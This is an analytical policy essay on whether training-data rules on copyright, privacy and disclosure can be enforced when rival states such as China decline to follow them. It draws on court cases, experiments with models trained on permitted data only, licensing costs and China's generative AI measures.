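# Whether training data rules can be enforced when rival states decline to follow them

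## Training data rules and the argument that rivals will ignore them

Training data is the material from which an AI model learns. The developer of a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, collects an enormous amount of text, copies it, converts the copies into numbers and feeds them through the model. The developer's software adjusts the model's internal values, called parameters, until the model predicts well which words come next. Developers of image, sound and video models do much the same. Most of the text comes from the open web, and the rest comes from books, newspapers, code archives, purchased collections and, increasingly, the output of other models. Much of this material belongs to someone, and some of it describes identifiable people.

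A training data rule is any law, contract term or shared norm that limits what developers may train a model on or requires them to disclose it. Critics object to unilateral restraint, in which a state holds its own developers to such a rule while a rival state does not. They argue that this weakens the state and protects nobody. In the American debate, the rival is nearly always China. Whether the critics are right depends on how much restraint weakens a state and whether anyone can make foreign developers comply.

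### Four kinds of rule

Copyright gives authors control over the copying of their works, and training begins with copying, so a developer needs either permission or an exception. Several countries have a text and data mining exception, which lets people copy works for computer analysis without a licence. In some of these countries, authors can opt out by stating, ideally in machine-readable form, that nobody may mine their work. Many websites do this with a robots.txt file, which lists the pages that automated crawlers should not visit.

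Personal data law protects the people the data describes, regardless of who owns the text. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a developer needs a legal basis for processing personal data even when the data is public, and must tell people about the processing and let them object. Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh recount in *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering* (2026) that Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI in March 2023 to stop processing Italian users' data. Within a month OpenAI had offered a privacy notice and a right for Europeans to opt out of training. The authority accepted these changes but still fined the company €15 million in December 2024, and OpenAI announced an appeal.

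Under disclosure rules, developers can choose their training data but must describe it publicly. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the data used to train them. California has a similar law, which took effect in January 2026.

Contract terms can cover material that copyright may not protect. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models. The ban is aimed at distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. American copyright law protects only works with a human author, so if a competitor copies a model's outputs, the developer may have little basis to sue except the contract. That contract binds only those who agreed to it.

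Any of these rules can apply to the act of training or to the finished product. A provenance rule applies to the product, and makes whether it is lawful or can be sold depend on where its inputs came from and how the maker obtained them. This matters especially for foreign developers, because a government that cannot inspect a data centre abroad can still decide what is sold at home.

### Where the law stands in late 2026

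Article 4 of the European Union's 2019 Copyright Directive allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining unless the rightsholder has opted out. A separate exception for research organisations has no opt-out. Kyrychenko and colleagues describe the application of Article 4 to AI training as legally uncertain, and a Munich court added to the doubt in November 2025 when it held OpenAI liable over song lyrics that its models had memorised. The AI Act also requires providers to have a policy for honouring opt-outs. Constantin (2026) points out in *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight* that this duty applies to every provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the training happened.

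Japan is far more permissive. Since January 2019, Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act has let developers use works for commercial or non-commercial information analysis, unless the use would unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner. Owners cannot opt out. Section 244 of Singapore's Copyright Act, enacted in 2021, also covers commercial use. It requires lawful access to the work, and Singaporean law voids contract terms that exclude the exception.

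The United States has no statute on whether developers may train AI on copyrighted works. Its courts apply fair use, under which a judge weighs the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. By October 2025, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *The Fair Use Triangle* (2025) counted three trial court decisions on AI training, two in favour of the developer and one against. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use but that building a library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also found for the developer and, according to *Training on Trial* (2026), did not treat the pirated source as decisive. But he warned that training would often be unlawful because models could flood the market with competing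 works, a theory of harm known as market dilution. Alsup rejected this theory and, PYMNTS reports, compared it to a complaint about "training schoolchildren to write well".

On September 29, 2026, the third case, *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, produced the first American appeals ruling on AI training. Ross had built a legal search tool to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service, and had used Westlaw's headnotes (editors' short summaries of points of law) to write its training questions. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court that covers Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, held that this was not fair use. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that 2,243 of some 28 million headnotes were copied, and that a contractor had found them an easy way to frame questions, although the underlying court opinions were free to all. The judges replied that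 "ease is not a justification for copying". They also stressed that Ross had not built a generative model, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

Commentators disagree about how much of this applies to ChatGPT. *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) takes the rightsholders' view that much of it does. *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (Authors Alliance, 2026), from a writers' group friendly to fair use, argues that the court should not have given the headnotes such protection. The next large test is the group of suits that the *New York Times*, other publishers and authors have brought against OpenAI before Judge Sidney Stein in New York. In the autumn of 2026, both sides were seeking judgment without a trial.

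### Territoriality and the TRIPS floor

Copyright is territorial, meaning that a country's copyright law governs only acts done in that country. If a developer copies a French author's novel onto a server in Tokyo, Japanese law determines whether the copying was lawful, even if the resulting model has users in Paris. Developers can therefore choose, to some extent, which country's copyright law applies to their training by deciding where to train.

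The TRIPS agreement, in force since 1995, limits how far national copyright laws can diverge. It binds all members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), including China since 2001. Members must treat foreign authors at least as well as their own, follow most of the older Berne Convention on copyright, and provide effective courts and remedies. They may make exceptions only for special cases that do not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm its owner's interests. No WTO dispute has tested an exception for AI training against that standard, and the wording is loose enough that Japan and the EU can each maintain that they meet it.

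TRIPS binds states, not companies, so an author cannot sue a developer under it. Only another government can complain, and the most it can win is permission to retaliate in trade. That may achieve little, as the United States has shown. In 2000 a WTO panel found that a US copyright exception letting bars and restaurants play broadcast music without paying broke the agreement. The US government paid Europe compensation for a few years, but Congress kept the exception.

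### The argument from rivalry

*Copyright, AI, and Great Power Competition* (2025), a paper from the Foundation for American Innovation, an American technology policy think tank, counted 38 open copyright suits against AI developers in January 2025. Some plaintiffs wanted courts to order developers to destroy datasets and retrain models. The paper predicted that if the plaintiffs won, the American industry would suffer "irreparable harm" and China would lead in AI as a result.

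OpenAI made this argument to the White House in March 2025, when the government was drafting its AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025), the company's vice president for global affairs, wrote that China benefits from "copyright arbitrage" because democracies either fail to protect training by statute, as in the United States, or reduce the supply of data through opt-outs, as in the EU. He argued that Chinese developers are unlikely to respect either regime and probably have all the same data already, so American laboratories would fall behind while authors gained little. President Trump was blunter in a speech in July 2025, on the day his administration published the plan, saying that nobody could run a successful AI programme while paying for every article and book a model learned from, and that China was not doing so.

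Other proponents argue that data is one of three inputs to AI, along with talent and computing power, and that it is running short. The Foundation for American Innovation's *In the AI Race, Copyright Is the United States’s Greatest Hurdle* (2025) cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that developers will use up all public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. It also warns that copyright damages could bankrupt developers. American law allows up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement. At that rate, Anthropic would have owed $72 billion for the roughly 480,000 books in its settlement, instead of $1.5 billion.

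Just Security's *AI Copyright Wars Threaten U.S. Technological Primacy* (July 2025) offers perhaps the cleverest version of this argument. It grants that creators have a compelling grievance, but argues that strict enforcement at home would hurt them. If Chinese models improve because their makers train on everything, they will win customers around the world, and China's looser practices will become the global norm.

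The argument became official policy in court on September 1, 2026. In a statement of interest, a filing that lets the US government give its view in other people's lawsuits, Justice Department lawyers told Judge Stein that training on copyrighted text is fair use. Rules that hamper the industry, they wrote in the text that The Intercept's *Intercept Copyright Lawsuit* (2026) reproduces, "threaten national security" and favour adversaries "who are not so encumbered". They added that only the largest companies could afford licence fees. (That is an argument about competition inside the United States, and it would stand even if every Chinese developer paid.)

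### What rightsholders and scholars reply

Rightsholders mostly reply that the cost is financial and that the industry can afford it. Constantin quotes a *New York Times* spokesperson as saying that the administration was siding with a handful of trillion-dollar companies that simply need to pay fairly. In a brief to Judge Stein, the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rightsholders, argues that robust licensing markets for training already exist, and that a developer who knowingly used pirated copies should find it much harder to claim fair use.

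The bill matters to the rivalry argument because licence fees and opt-outs affect a model differently. A developer that pays for a newspaper's archive still trains on it, so the model is no worse and the money moves from one domestic industry to another. If the owner opts out and will not waive the opt-out at any price, the developer loses the text. Lehane's complaint about the EU is about lost data and Trump's is about payment, so evidence for one does little to support the other.

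In a footnote to The Intercept's text, Justice Department lawyers take no position on whether licensing would be feasible or whether compulsory payment would be an existential threat. They claim only a "competitive disadvantage" against countries that do not consistently respect American intellectual property law. They also acknowledge that publishers have already signed agreements to supply paywalled and real-time content.

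Scholars do not fit neatly into either camp. The law professor Matthew Sag thinks the department is mostly right about copyright, for reasons that have little to do with China. *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* (Sag, 2026) mainly argues that training extracts patterns from works without communicating their expression to the public, which courts have long allowed for search engines and plagiarism detectors. Sag also doubts that licensing, the rightsholders' remedy, can work at the scale required. It can cover millions of rights, as it does in music, but in Sag's view no market will form for the trillions of tokens (word fragments) that a leading model needs. If that is correct, a general duty to license would in practice remove data, and the harm would be greater than the *Times* suggests. The US Copyright Office leans the other way on market dilution. *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal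 Brief* (Albanese, 2026) reports that the department said in a footnote that the Office's view deserves no deference.

Judges have not yet decided a case on the basis of the race with China. Ross lost in the Third Circuit after arguing that a ruling against it would stall AI development.

### Three premises

The rivalry argument rests on three separate claims, and its proponents usually assert them together.

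*Restraint reduces capability.* The argument assumes that models trained under the rule are worse, arrive later or cost more than they would without it. Researchers have begun to test this by training models on permitted data alone.

The argument that rivals will ignore training data rules holds only if Chinese developers are in fact free of comparable limits. China's 2023 measures on generative AI require providers to respect intellectual property, so the claim has to be about practice as well as statute. The Foundation for American Innovation is on the proponents' side, but its *Global Copyright Risks for AI Training* (2025) complicates the claim. It found the EU, the United States, Japan and China converging on some exception for training, on differing conditions, with "surprisingly high risk" in the United States. American developers may well face the greater legal risk, but the paper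 does not describe China as having no rules.

The claim that the rival cannot be made to comply has the least support. Lehane wrote that American state laws on AI are "easier to enforce" against domestic companies than against Chinese ones. That is surely true, but it means only that enforcement against Chinese companies is harder, not that it is impossible. A government could still impose a market access condition, a rule that a product must satisfy to be sold in a territory, wherever it was made.

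The argument that a country should repeal its training data rule because a rival will ignore it depends on three claims: the rule puts the country at a disadvantage, the rival is not similarly restrained, and outsiders cannot make the rival comply. If outsiders can, the sensible response is to enforce the rule against the rival and keep it in place at home. Even if all three claims are true, it does not follow that the rule is a mistake, because it also does some good domestically.

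### A payoff table

Suppose two states, A and B, each choose whether to restrain their developers. A state that does so loses 1 unit (*c*) because its models are weaker or more expensive, and gains 2 units (*b*) of domestic benefit, such as income for authors, privacy and a continuing supply of new writing. If only one state restrains its developers, it also loses 3 units of standing (*g*) to the other. The numbers are invented, and only their proportions matter.

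| | B restrains | B trains freely |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A: 1, B: 1 | A: −2, B: 3 |
| **A trains freely** | A: 3, B: −2 | A: 0, B: 0 |

With these numbers, A does worse by restraining whatever B does. If B restrains, A gets 1 by restraining too and 3 by training freely. If B trains freely, A gets −2 by restraining and 0 by training freely. Either way, restraint changes A's result by *b* − *c* − *g*, which is 2 − 1 − 3 = −2. The same is true for B, so both train freely and get 0, although each would get 1 if both restrained. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the situation described in the rivalry argument.

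If the domestic benefit rises from 2 to 5, A gets 1 by restraining alone, compared with 0 if neither side restrains, and 4 by restraining alongside B, compared with 3 if only B restrains. So A should keep its rule even if B never adopts one. If the benefit is below 1, the rule is bad even if every country follows it. Whether the rule is worth having therefore depends on the rival's behaviour only when *b* is larger than *c* but smaller than *c* + *g*.

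People who disagree about training data rules often disagree about *g*. Someone who thinks the American lead is fragile, as the Foundation for American Innovation does, will set *g* high, because a small handicap can change who is ahead in a close race. The same handicap changes little if the lead is several years. *c* depends on the form of the rule. Licence fees, which the Justice Department calls "large subsidies for old mainstream media", are mostly a transfer when one American industry pays another. They are a national loss only to the extent that they slow developers down or flow abroad.

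In the table's original version, getting B to restrain itself raises A's payoff from −2 to 1, so A should be willing to give up as much as 3 units to enforce the rules. B loses 2 units by joining, so it would need to expect a larger penalty for refusing.

### The compliance condition

The same comparison applies to a single company. A party obeys a rule when

**d × L > C**

Here *d* is the chance that somebody detects a breach and can prove it to an authority able to act. *L* is the loss that authority can impose through fines it can collect, sales it can block and supplies it can cut off. *C* is the cost of obeying, which covers licences, filtering, record-keeping and any income lost because the model is weaker.

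A hypothetical foreign developer earns €80 million a year in profit from a regulated market, and obeying the market's training data rule would cost it €30 million (*C*) over two years. If the regulator proves a breach, it bars the model for two years and collects a fine of €40 million, so the developer's loss, *L*, is 160 + 40 = €200 million. If the chance of detection is one in four, the expected loss from cheating is €50 million and the developer complies, but if the chance is one in ten, the expected loss falls to €20 million and it cheats. The break-even chance of detection is *C* divided by *L*, here 15 per cent.

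A larger fine would lower that threshold, but only for a developer that wants to stay in the market. A developer that earns €10 million a year there would make €20 million over the two years, less than the €30 million cost of complying. If the fine is high enough, it will withdraw and keep training its model abroad as before. For a developer with no sales, assets or suppliers within the regulator's reach, *L* is close to zero, and even perfect detection will not make it comply.

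## What is lost by training only on permitted data

How much capability a model loses under a training data rule depends on what the rule demands. The strictest rule would allow only text that is out of copyright or that its owner has licensed for any use, while an opt-out rule removes only text that owners have withdrawn. Researchers have trained models under both, and the results differ so much that evidence about one rule is of little use in judging the other.

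### Openly licensed text only

For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) gathered eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, including research papers, patents, court opinions, parliamentary debates, old books, Wikipedia and open-source code. They left out anything whose licence barred commercial use or adaptation. They also left out text written by language models, because nobody has settled whether a model trained on unlicensed text can produce output that is free to license.

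To isolate the effect of the data, Kandpal and colleagues trained identical models of 1.7 billion parameters, each on 28 billion tokens from a different dataset, and gave them seven tests of knowledge and common sense. The model trained on permitted data, the filtered Common Pile, averaged 40.8 per cent, while the one trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered collection of unlicensed web pages, averaged 43.7. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the Common Pile model scored 29.5 and the FineWeb model 29.1, but guessing would score 25, so models this small do little better than chance. The Common Pile model did much worse on HellaSwag, where models choose the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, scoring 39.9 against 48.2 for the FineWeb model. The Common Pile is rich in scholarship, but Kandpal and colleagues point out that it has few personal blogs, tutorials or pages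 about hobbies and sport.

They then trained two larger models, called Comma, each with 7 billion parameters. The table compares them with Meta's first two Llama models, which were the same size and had roughly the same training budget, and with Alibaba's much more heavily trained Qwen3. HumanEval measures how often a model solves a short programming task within ten attempts.

| Model | Tokens | MMLU | HellaSwag | HumanEval | Average of 11 tests |
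|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma 1T | 1 trillion | 42.4 | 62.6 | 36.5 | 54.7 |
| Llama 1 7B | 1 trillion | 34.8 | 76.2 | 19.9 | 53.4 |
| Comma 2T | 2 trillion | 49.8 | 64.4 | 44.2 | 57.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 45.8 | 76.2 | 26.1 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 77.0 | 77.0 | 94.5 | 71.3 |

Both Comma models beat their Llama counterparts on average, but only because they do better on programming tests, and code is plentiful under open licences. Without the two programming tests, Llama 1 leads by 1.0 points and Llama 2 by 1.5. The Llama models also date from 2023, and developers have since learned a great deal about filtering web text. The comparison with FineWeb therefore better shows how much performance is lost by training only on permitted data.

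Quantity is the bigger problem. After filtering, the Common Pile came to 1.8 terabytes, or about 460 billion tokens. Kandpal and colleagues repeated many of the sources six times to reach 1 trillion tokens, and for the longer run they repeated the whole mixture, so some sources were used up to 16 times. Qwen3 was trained on about 78 times as many tokens as the filtered Common Pile contains, though Qwen3's tokens were not all English or unique. The supply of openly licensed text is growing, and about half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later, but a developer limited to such text today would run out very early in a modern training run.

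### Honouring opt-outs

Opt-outs remove far less data. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) started from FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages. They deleted every page whose site was blocking AI crawlers in January 2025, including copies collected before the block, which removed 8 per cent of the tokens. They then trained two models of 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, one using the full collection and the other using the compliant version.

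On ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the compliant model averaged 42.8 per cent and the other 42.5. Its lead came from one test, WinoGrande, where it scored 57.5 against 52.2. On the remaining nine it trailed by an average of 0.3 points. With only one run of each model, neither difference means much. When Fan and colleagues also removed 1,158 news publishers, and with them another 4 per cent of the tokens, the average was 42.6.

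The developer lost little by honouring opt-outs, partly because copies of the excluded text stayed in the training data. Before filtering, 0.354 per cent of documents shared a run of 50 tokens with a *New York Times* article. Afterwards 0.267 per cent still did, about three-quarters of the original share, largely because other sites had republished the text. The opt-out therefore gave the *Times* little protection. A stricter rule that also removed the copies would probably cause a larger loss, but nobody has measured how much larger.

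The results differed for biomedicine, where the sites that had opted out included WebMD, Healthline and the journal publisher BioMed Central. Fan and colleagues took a compliant model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and trained it on 100 billion more, with or without the withheld medical pages. With those pages, its score on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, rose from 61.4 to 63.0, and its score on factual claims about science and public health rose from 44.5 to 46.9. Restoring the withheld news or the withheld maths and science pages brought no consistent gain in those subjects.

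These effects are small, and the medical sites supplied about 10 billion tokens, compared with 1 billion from the news sites and 1.4 billion from the maths and science sites, so the experiment may partly have measured the amount of text rather than its subject. In a shorter version of the experiment, the medical pages did not improve the PubMedQA score. Specialist knowledge is still plausibly harder to replace than news, because fewer people repeat it. Fan and colleagues also found the compliant model weaker on facts from tables and lists, and on questions written to mislead. If the medical gap is real, a government could close much of it by arranging licences with a few large publishers, which is a much smaller step than repealing the opt-out.

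### Apertus

The Swiss Apertus project applied the same kind of opt-out at a scale closer to commercial practice. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, that Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. Honouring opt-outs removed about 8 per cent of the English text and 4 per cent of the text in other languages. The developers also removed toxic pages and personal identifiers such as email addresses, and skipped some tokens during training to keep the models from memorising long passages.

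Their own tests compare the models with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run but whose developers do not publish the training data.

| Model, before chat training | Language understanding | Factual knowledge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 65.8 | 56.9 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.4 | 53.2 | 63.4 |
| Apertus 70B | 67.5 | 58.9 | 65.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3 | 66.7 | 75.9 |
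| Qwen2.5 72B | 69.8 | 72.5 | 83.3 |

The smaller Apertus model matches Meta's, while the larger one falls well behind on facts. Restricting training data may hurt larger models more, but some of the gap is likely due to an engineering mistake. When the Swiss team returned to the 70B model a year later, they found that it learned better at twice the original learning rate (the size of the adjustments made at each step). Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Apertus 1.5* that the original rate was probably too low.

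The first Apertus models were weaker still at maths and programming. After chat training, the 70B model averaged 54.4 on these tests, while Llama 3.3 70B averaged 74.3. Hernández-Cano and colleagues note that most of the competing models had additional reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers, and Apertus did not.

Swiss AI released Apertus 1.5 in July 2026. According to its release description, *Apertus v1.5 8B*, it trained the 8B model on a further 4 trillion tokens and the 70B on a further 2 trillion, for totals of 19 trillion and 17 trillion. It also added images and audio, and an optional mode in which the model reasons before it answers, which raised the 8B model's maths results by up to 20 points. The data rule had not changed, so missing web pages cannot have been the main obstacle to better results. Xu and colleagues report that the 8B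 model follows instructions better than every model they compared it with, including the open-weight ones, but they acknowledge that fully open models in general still trail.

Apertus cannot show how good a compliant model would be with a leading laboratory's budget. The team stopped training the 70B model at half the intended number of tokens to free computing time for its next project. Project leader Imanol Schlag said in an announcement by the supercomputing centre CSCS (2026) that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". A successor is due in "months, not years", according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026).

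The project also used models from less scrupulous developers. Hernández-Cano and colleagues used Alibaba's Qwen3 to grade their model's answers on controversial topics, and trained partly on answers that other models had written. Using other developers' models this way can help a compliant developer recover some of what it gave up, much as distillation can replace missing data.

The Swiss rule also sacrifices little partly because it allows data to be used unless the owner objects. Xu and colleagues removed about 2 per cent of MINT-1T, a large collection of web pages with images, by excluding sites known to have opted out. Keeping only sites that appeared in their database of robots.txt files would have removed about 96 per cent. They could not apply opt-outs at all to some image collections, because the records did not show which page an image came from. If a legislature instead forbade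 use unless the owner agreed, it would cause a loss that neither Apertus nor Fan's experiment measured.

### Pirated books

Few books in copyright are freely available on the open web, so republication is less likely to make up for their absence. In *Cloze Encounters*, Jia and Nagaraj (2025) studied how much access to such books matters. They used 12,916 books, some of which were in Books3, a pirated collection that circulated among AI developers. They gave GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini models passages with a character's name removed and asked for the missing name.

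Jia and Nagaraj found that including a book in Books3, a collection of pirated books, significantly improved models' answers about it. The improvement was larger for obscure books than for famous ones, and it varied between models. Simply comparing books in the collection with books outside it would mislead, because popular books are more likely to be pirated and also more likely to be quoted across the web. Jia and Nagaraj therefore used the pattern of publication years in Books3, assuming that the year affects whether a book is in the collection but has no separate effect on how well a model knows it.

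In *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, Sag puts the reported gain at 21 to 23 per cent for some models and calls it an artefact of the method and of a very narrow definition of performance. He is surely right about the definition. Supplying a character's name shows that a model retains details from a book, but a model that cannot do so may write and reason just as well. The difference between obscure and famous books is more informative. It fits Fan and colleagues' finding about news that a model learns about widely discussed works even without training on the originals, but needs the originals of works that few people discuss.

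### From small models to the frontier

Nobody appears to have published a pair of models near the scale of a leading commercial system that differ only in whether they were trained solely on permitted data. The matched experiments used models with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, and the comparisons of larger models don't separate the effect of the data from differences in budget and skill.

The loss may well be larger for frontier models. Fan and colleagues note, as a limitation of their study, that larger models memorise more, so these models can gain more from rare text that a small model would forget. They also use far more data, so their developers would run short of permitted data sooner. And an average over general tests can hide a loss that matters to a particular customer, such as a hospital.

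However, laboratories now get much of their improvement from reinforcement learning and model-generated text, and newspapers can't withdraw either. The jump in Apertus's maths results is a modest example. My reading of the evidence would be wrong if frontier models depended heavily on pages whose owners have opted out, but nothing so far suggests that they do.

An opt-out rule therefore seems to reduce models' general ability only slightly, though its effect in specialist fields is uncertain. A rule that allowed only openly licensed data would be a serious handicap. The effect of a duty to license would fall between the two, depending on what owners will sell and at what price.

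### The price of permission

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement in *Bartz* is the best-known payment for training material. It compensated for past piracy and gave Anthropic no licence for future training. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on data centres, chips and other capital projects in 2025, and their budgets for 2026 are much larger. The settlement equals 0.37 per cent of the 2025 total, or about 32 hours of their spending.

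Anthropic is not one of those four companies, and the sum was considerable for it. The settlement equalled 11.5 per cent of the $13 billion that Anthropic raised from investors in September 2025, the month the terms became public.

Licences have been cheaper. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's agreement with News Corp could be worth more than $250 million over five years, and that Amazon pays the *New York Times* $20 million to $25 million a year. Reuters put Google's agreement with Reddit at about $60 million a year. A company paying for all three would spend roughly $135 million a year (50 + 25 + 60), or 0.03 per cent of the four companies' capital spending. A hundred agreements the size of News Corp's would cost $5 billion a year, or 1.2 per cent.

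HarperCollins offered its authors a three-year AI licence at $5,000 a title, split equally between author and publisher. At that price, licensing the roughly 480,000 books in the Anthropic settlement would cost $2.4 billion for three years, or $800 million a year. Such agreements cover only a small fraction of the web, and Kandpal and colleagues cite an estimate that paying the people who wrote training data even low wages would cost billions of dollars.

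The largest companies could afford bills of this size. A start-up with $50 million to spend on a model could not, because a single agreement like News Corp's would use up its budget in a year. But the race with China depends mainly on how well the leading laboratories do.

### Does permissive law attract developers?

A country might lose more if its developers moved abroad. Japan and Singapore have had permissive copyright exceptions for years, yet the leading general-purpose models come from the United States, where the law is unsettled, and from China. Capital, chips and researchers seem to matter more. This evidence is weak, because nobody knows how much AI development Japan would have had under a stricter law, but it counts against the idea that copyright law determines where laboratories go.

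The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 required the British government to publish an economic assessment of the question. Ministers had to compare four options: leaving the law unchanged, requiring licences in all cases, creating a broad copyright exception, and creating an exception with an opt-out. They favoured the opt-out when they consulted the public in December 2024, but no longer had a preferred option when they published the assessment in March 2026. Protests from musicians and authors may explain the change as well as the economics does.

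Biga (2026) gives much firmer numbers in *The Battle for Data*, a study written for the Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank, and paid for by Meta. He estimates that a text and data mining exception without restrictions would add €1.2 trillion to the EU's GDP by 2035. Under the present opt-out, the gain would be €942 billion, or 79 per cent of that. The €258 billion difference, about 1.4 per cent of one year's EU output, is his estimate of what the EU loses by letting owners refuse. He measures the €942 billion against an opt-in regime, under which developers would need permission for every work and, he assumes, AI development would slow substantially.

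The €942 billion figure depends mostly on that assumption. Biga argues that if every owner has a veto, the cost of finding and bargaining with them all will prevent many uses that would benefit everyone. This is a respectable argument, and the 96 per cent figure for MINT-1T gives it some support. But most of the economic gain from AI comes from using it, and European companies can use models trained elsewhere. An opt-in rule would cost Europe anything like €942 billion only if it kept those models out or made them much worse.

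Biga's estimate for the opt-out is also hard to reconcile with the experiments. He estimates that the opt-out would forfeit more than a fifth of the gain, whereas Fan and colleagues removed 8 per cent of the tokens and found no general loss. Legal uncertainty, the expense of compliance and the relocation of developers to more permissive countries, which Biga warns of, could explain some of the difference. But moving would help developers less than he suggests, because the AI Act's duty to respect opt-outs would still apply to any model they offered in the EU.

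The study favours keeping the opt-out over compulsory licensing, which would cost Meta a good deal more. Meta therefore has an interest in the result, though the funding is no reason to dismiss the study.

### Military systems

The Foundation for American Innovation applied the argument about rival states to defence, warning that victories for copyright owners would have "grave implications" for American military standing. American and European legislators have already limited how far training data rules apply to defence.

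Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems that are placed on the market or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The Act therefore does not apply to a targeting system that a company builds for a European army and sells to nobody else. But if the company builds the system on a general-purpose model that civilians can also buy, the model's provider must still publish a training summary and respect opt-outs. Copyright law also still applies, although a 2001 EU directive lets member states make exceptions for public security.

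Under US law (28 U.S.C. § 1498(b)), a copyright owner can sue only the United States when the government infringes, or when a contractor infringes on its behalf and with its authorisation or consent. The owner must sue in the Court of Federal Claims and can seek only money, so no judge can order the contractor to stop or to destroy a dataset. The owner may claim reasonable compensation, including minimum statutory damages of $750 a work. For 480,000 books, that minimum is $360 million, about a quarter of what Anthropic paid.

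The provision covers copying done for the government, but not copying by a laboratory that trains a model for the general market and later sells access to the Pentagon. The military now gets much of its AI this way. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Chinese military has also drawn on commercial models. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to it had adapted Meta's Llama. Defence systems built on a commercial model lose any capability that a training data rule removes from that model.

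The armed forces can recover some of what is lost. In Fan's biomedical experiment, adding the withheld pages at the end of training improved a compliant model. A defence ministry could do the same with a commercial model, and in the United States § 1498(b) would limit the copyright owners to compensation. Much of the data that military systems need is not in dispute. The Foundation for American Innovation's own examples are sensors, radar and computer vision, and armed forces collect a lot of the data for these themselves.

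A greater danger to defence would be a court ordering a commercial supplier to withdraw a model, or awarding damages large enough to bankrupt the supplier. Section 1498(b) would protect neither the supplier nor its military customers if the supplier had done the copying for its ordinary business. Congress could remove that risk by limiting the remedies against defence suppliers while leaving the rule in force for everyone else.

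## China's own rules on training data

On paper, Chinese developers face several comparable limits, though the rivalry argument also assumes they face none. China has required lawful training data since 2023, and its copyright statute has no exception for text and data mining. It is much less clear whether anyone enforces these rules for the benefit of authors.

### The Interim Measures

Seven Chinese government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (Chinese central government, 2023) in July 2023, and they took effect that August. Article 7 requires providers to use training data and foundation models from lawful sources and not to infringe others' intellectual property. To use personal information, providers need the person's consent or another legal basis. They must also take steps to make the data more truthful, accurate,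 objective and diverse.

Officials can require a provider to explain where its training data came from. If no other statute sets a penalty, they can issue a warning or order corrections, and they can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the breach is serious.

Article 2 limits these rules to services offered to the public in mainland China. It expressly exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. A laboratory can therefore train a model for its own research, or only for customers abroad, without complying with Article 7. It must still obey the Copyright Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, which have no such limit.

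Article 7 prohibits developers from infringing copyright but does not specify whether training infringes it. *Copyright Implications and Legal Responses to AI Training* (2025), a paper by Chinese legal scholars, argues that the drafters left this vague on purpose. The answer depends on Article 24 of the Copyright Law, which lists the uses that need no permission and does not include training. In *给AI模型训练商的中国法合规清单*, a compliance checklist for companies that train models, Cai and Qiu (2026) conclude that unlicensed training cannot rely on Article 24 even when the developer obtained its copies lawfully. Ye, Zhao and Lu (2026), of the law firm Han Kun, think that loading and storing works for training may well infringe copyright.

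Chinese law, read literally, is stricter than the European opt-out and far stricter than Japan's exception. The Supreme People's Court may have opened a way around it in 2011, when it told judges they could weigh four factors much like those of American fair use where innovation truly required it. Cai and Qiu report that lawyers disagree about whether this lets courts allow exceptions beyond the closed list in Article 24.

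### Source checks, samples and registration

The April 2023 draft of the Measures would have required a security assessment of every service offered to the public. According to the Library of Congress (2023), the final version requires one only for services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", a description broad enough to cover any general chatbot. Providers of such services must also register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025.

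To register, a provider assesses its model against a technical standard, the *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which TC260, a national standards committee, issued in February 2024. The standard is not a regulation, but *Copyright Implications* points out that it has normative force because providers must submit the assessment when they register. A formally voluntary national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

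Under the 2024 standard, a developer must sample each source before collecting from it and reject the source if more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or harmful. It must check again after collection, with the same limit. It needs a licence or contract for data it gets from others, and must keep records of what it crawls. It must also not collect material whose owner has refused, for instance through robots.txt. On paper, then, a registered Chinese developer must already honour opt-outs, much as a developer must under the European rules.

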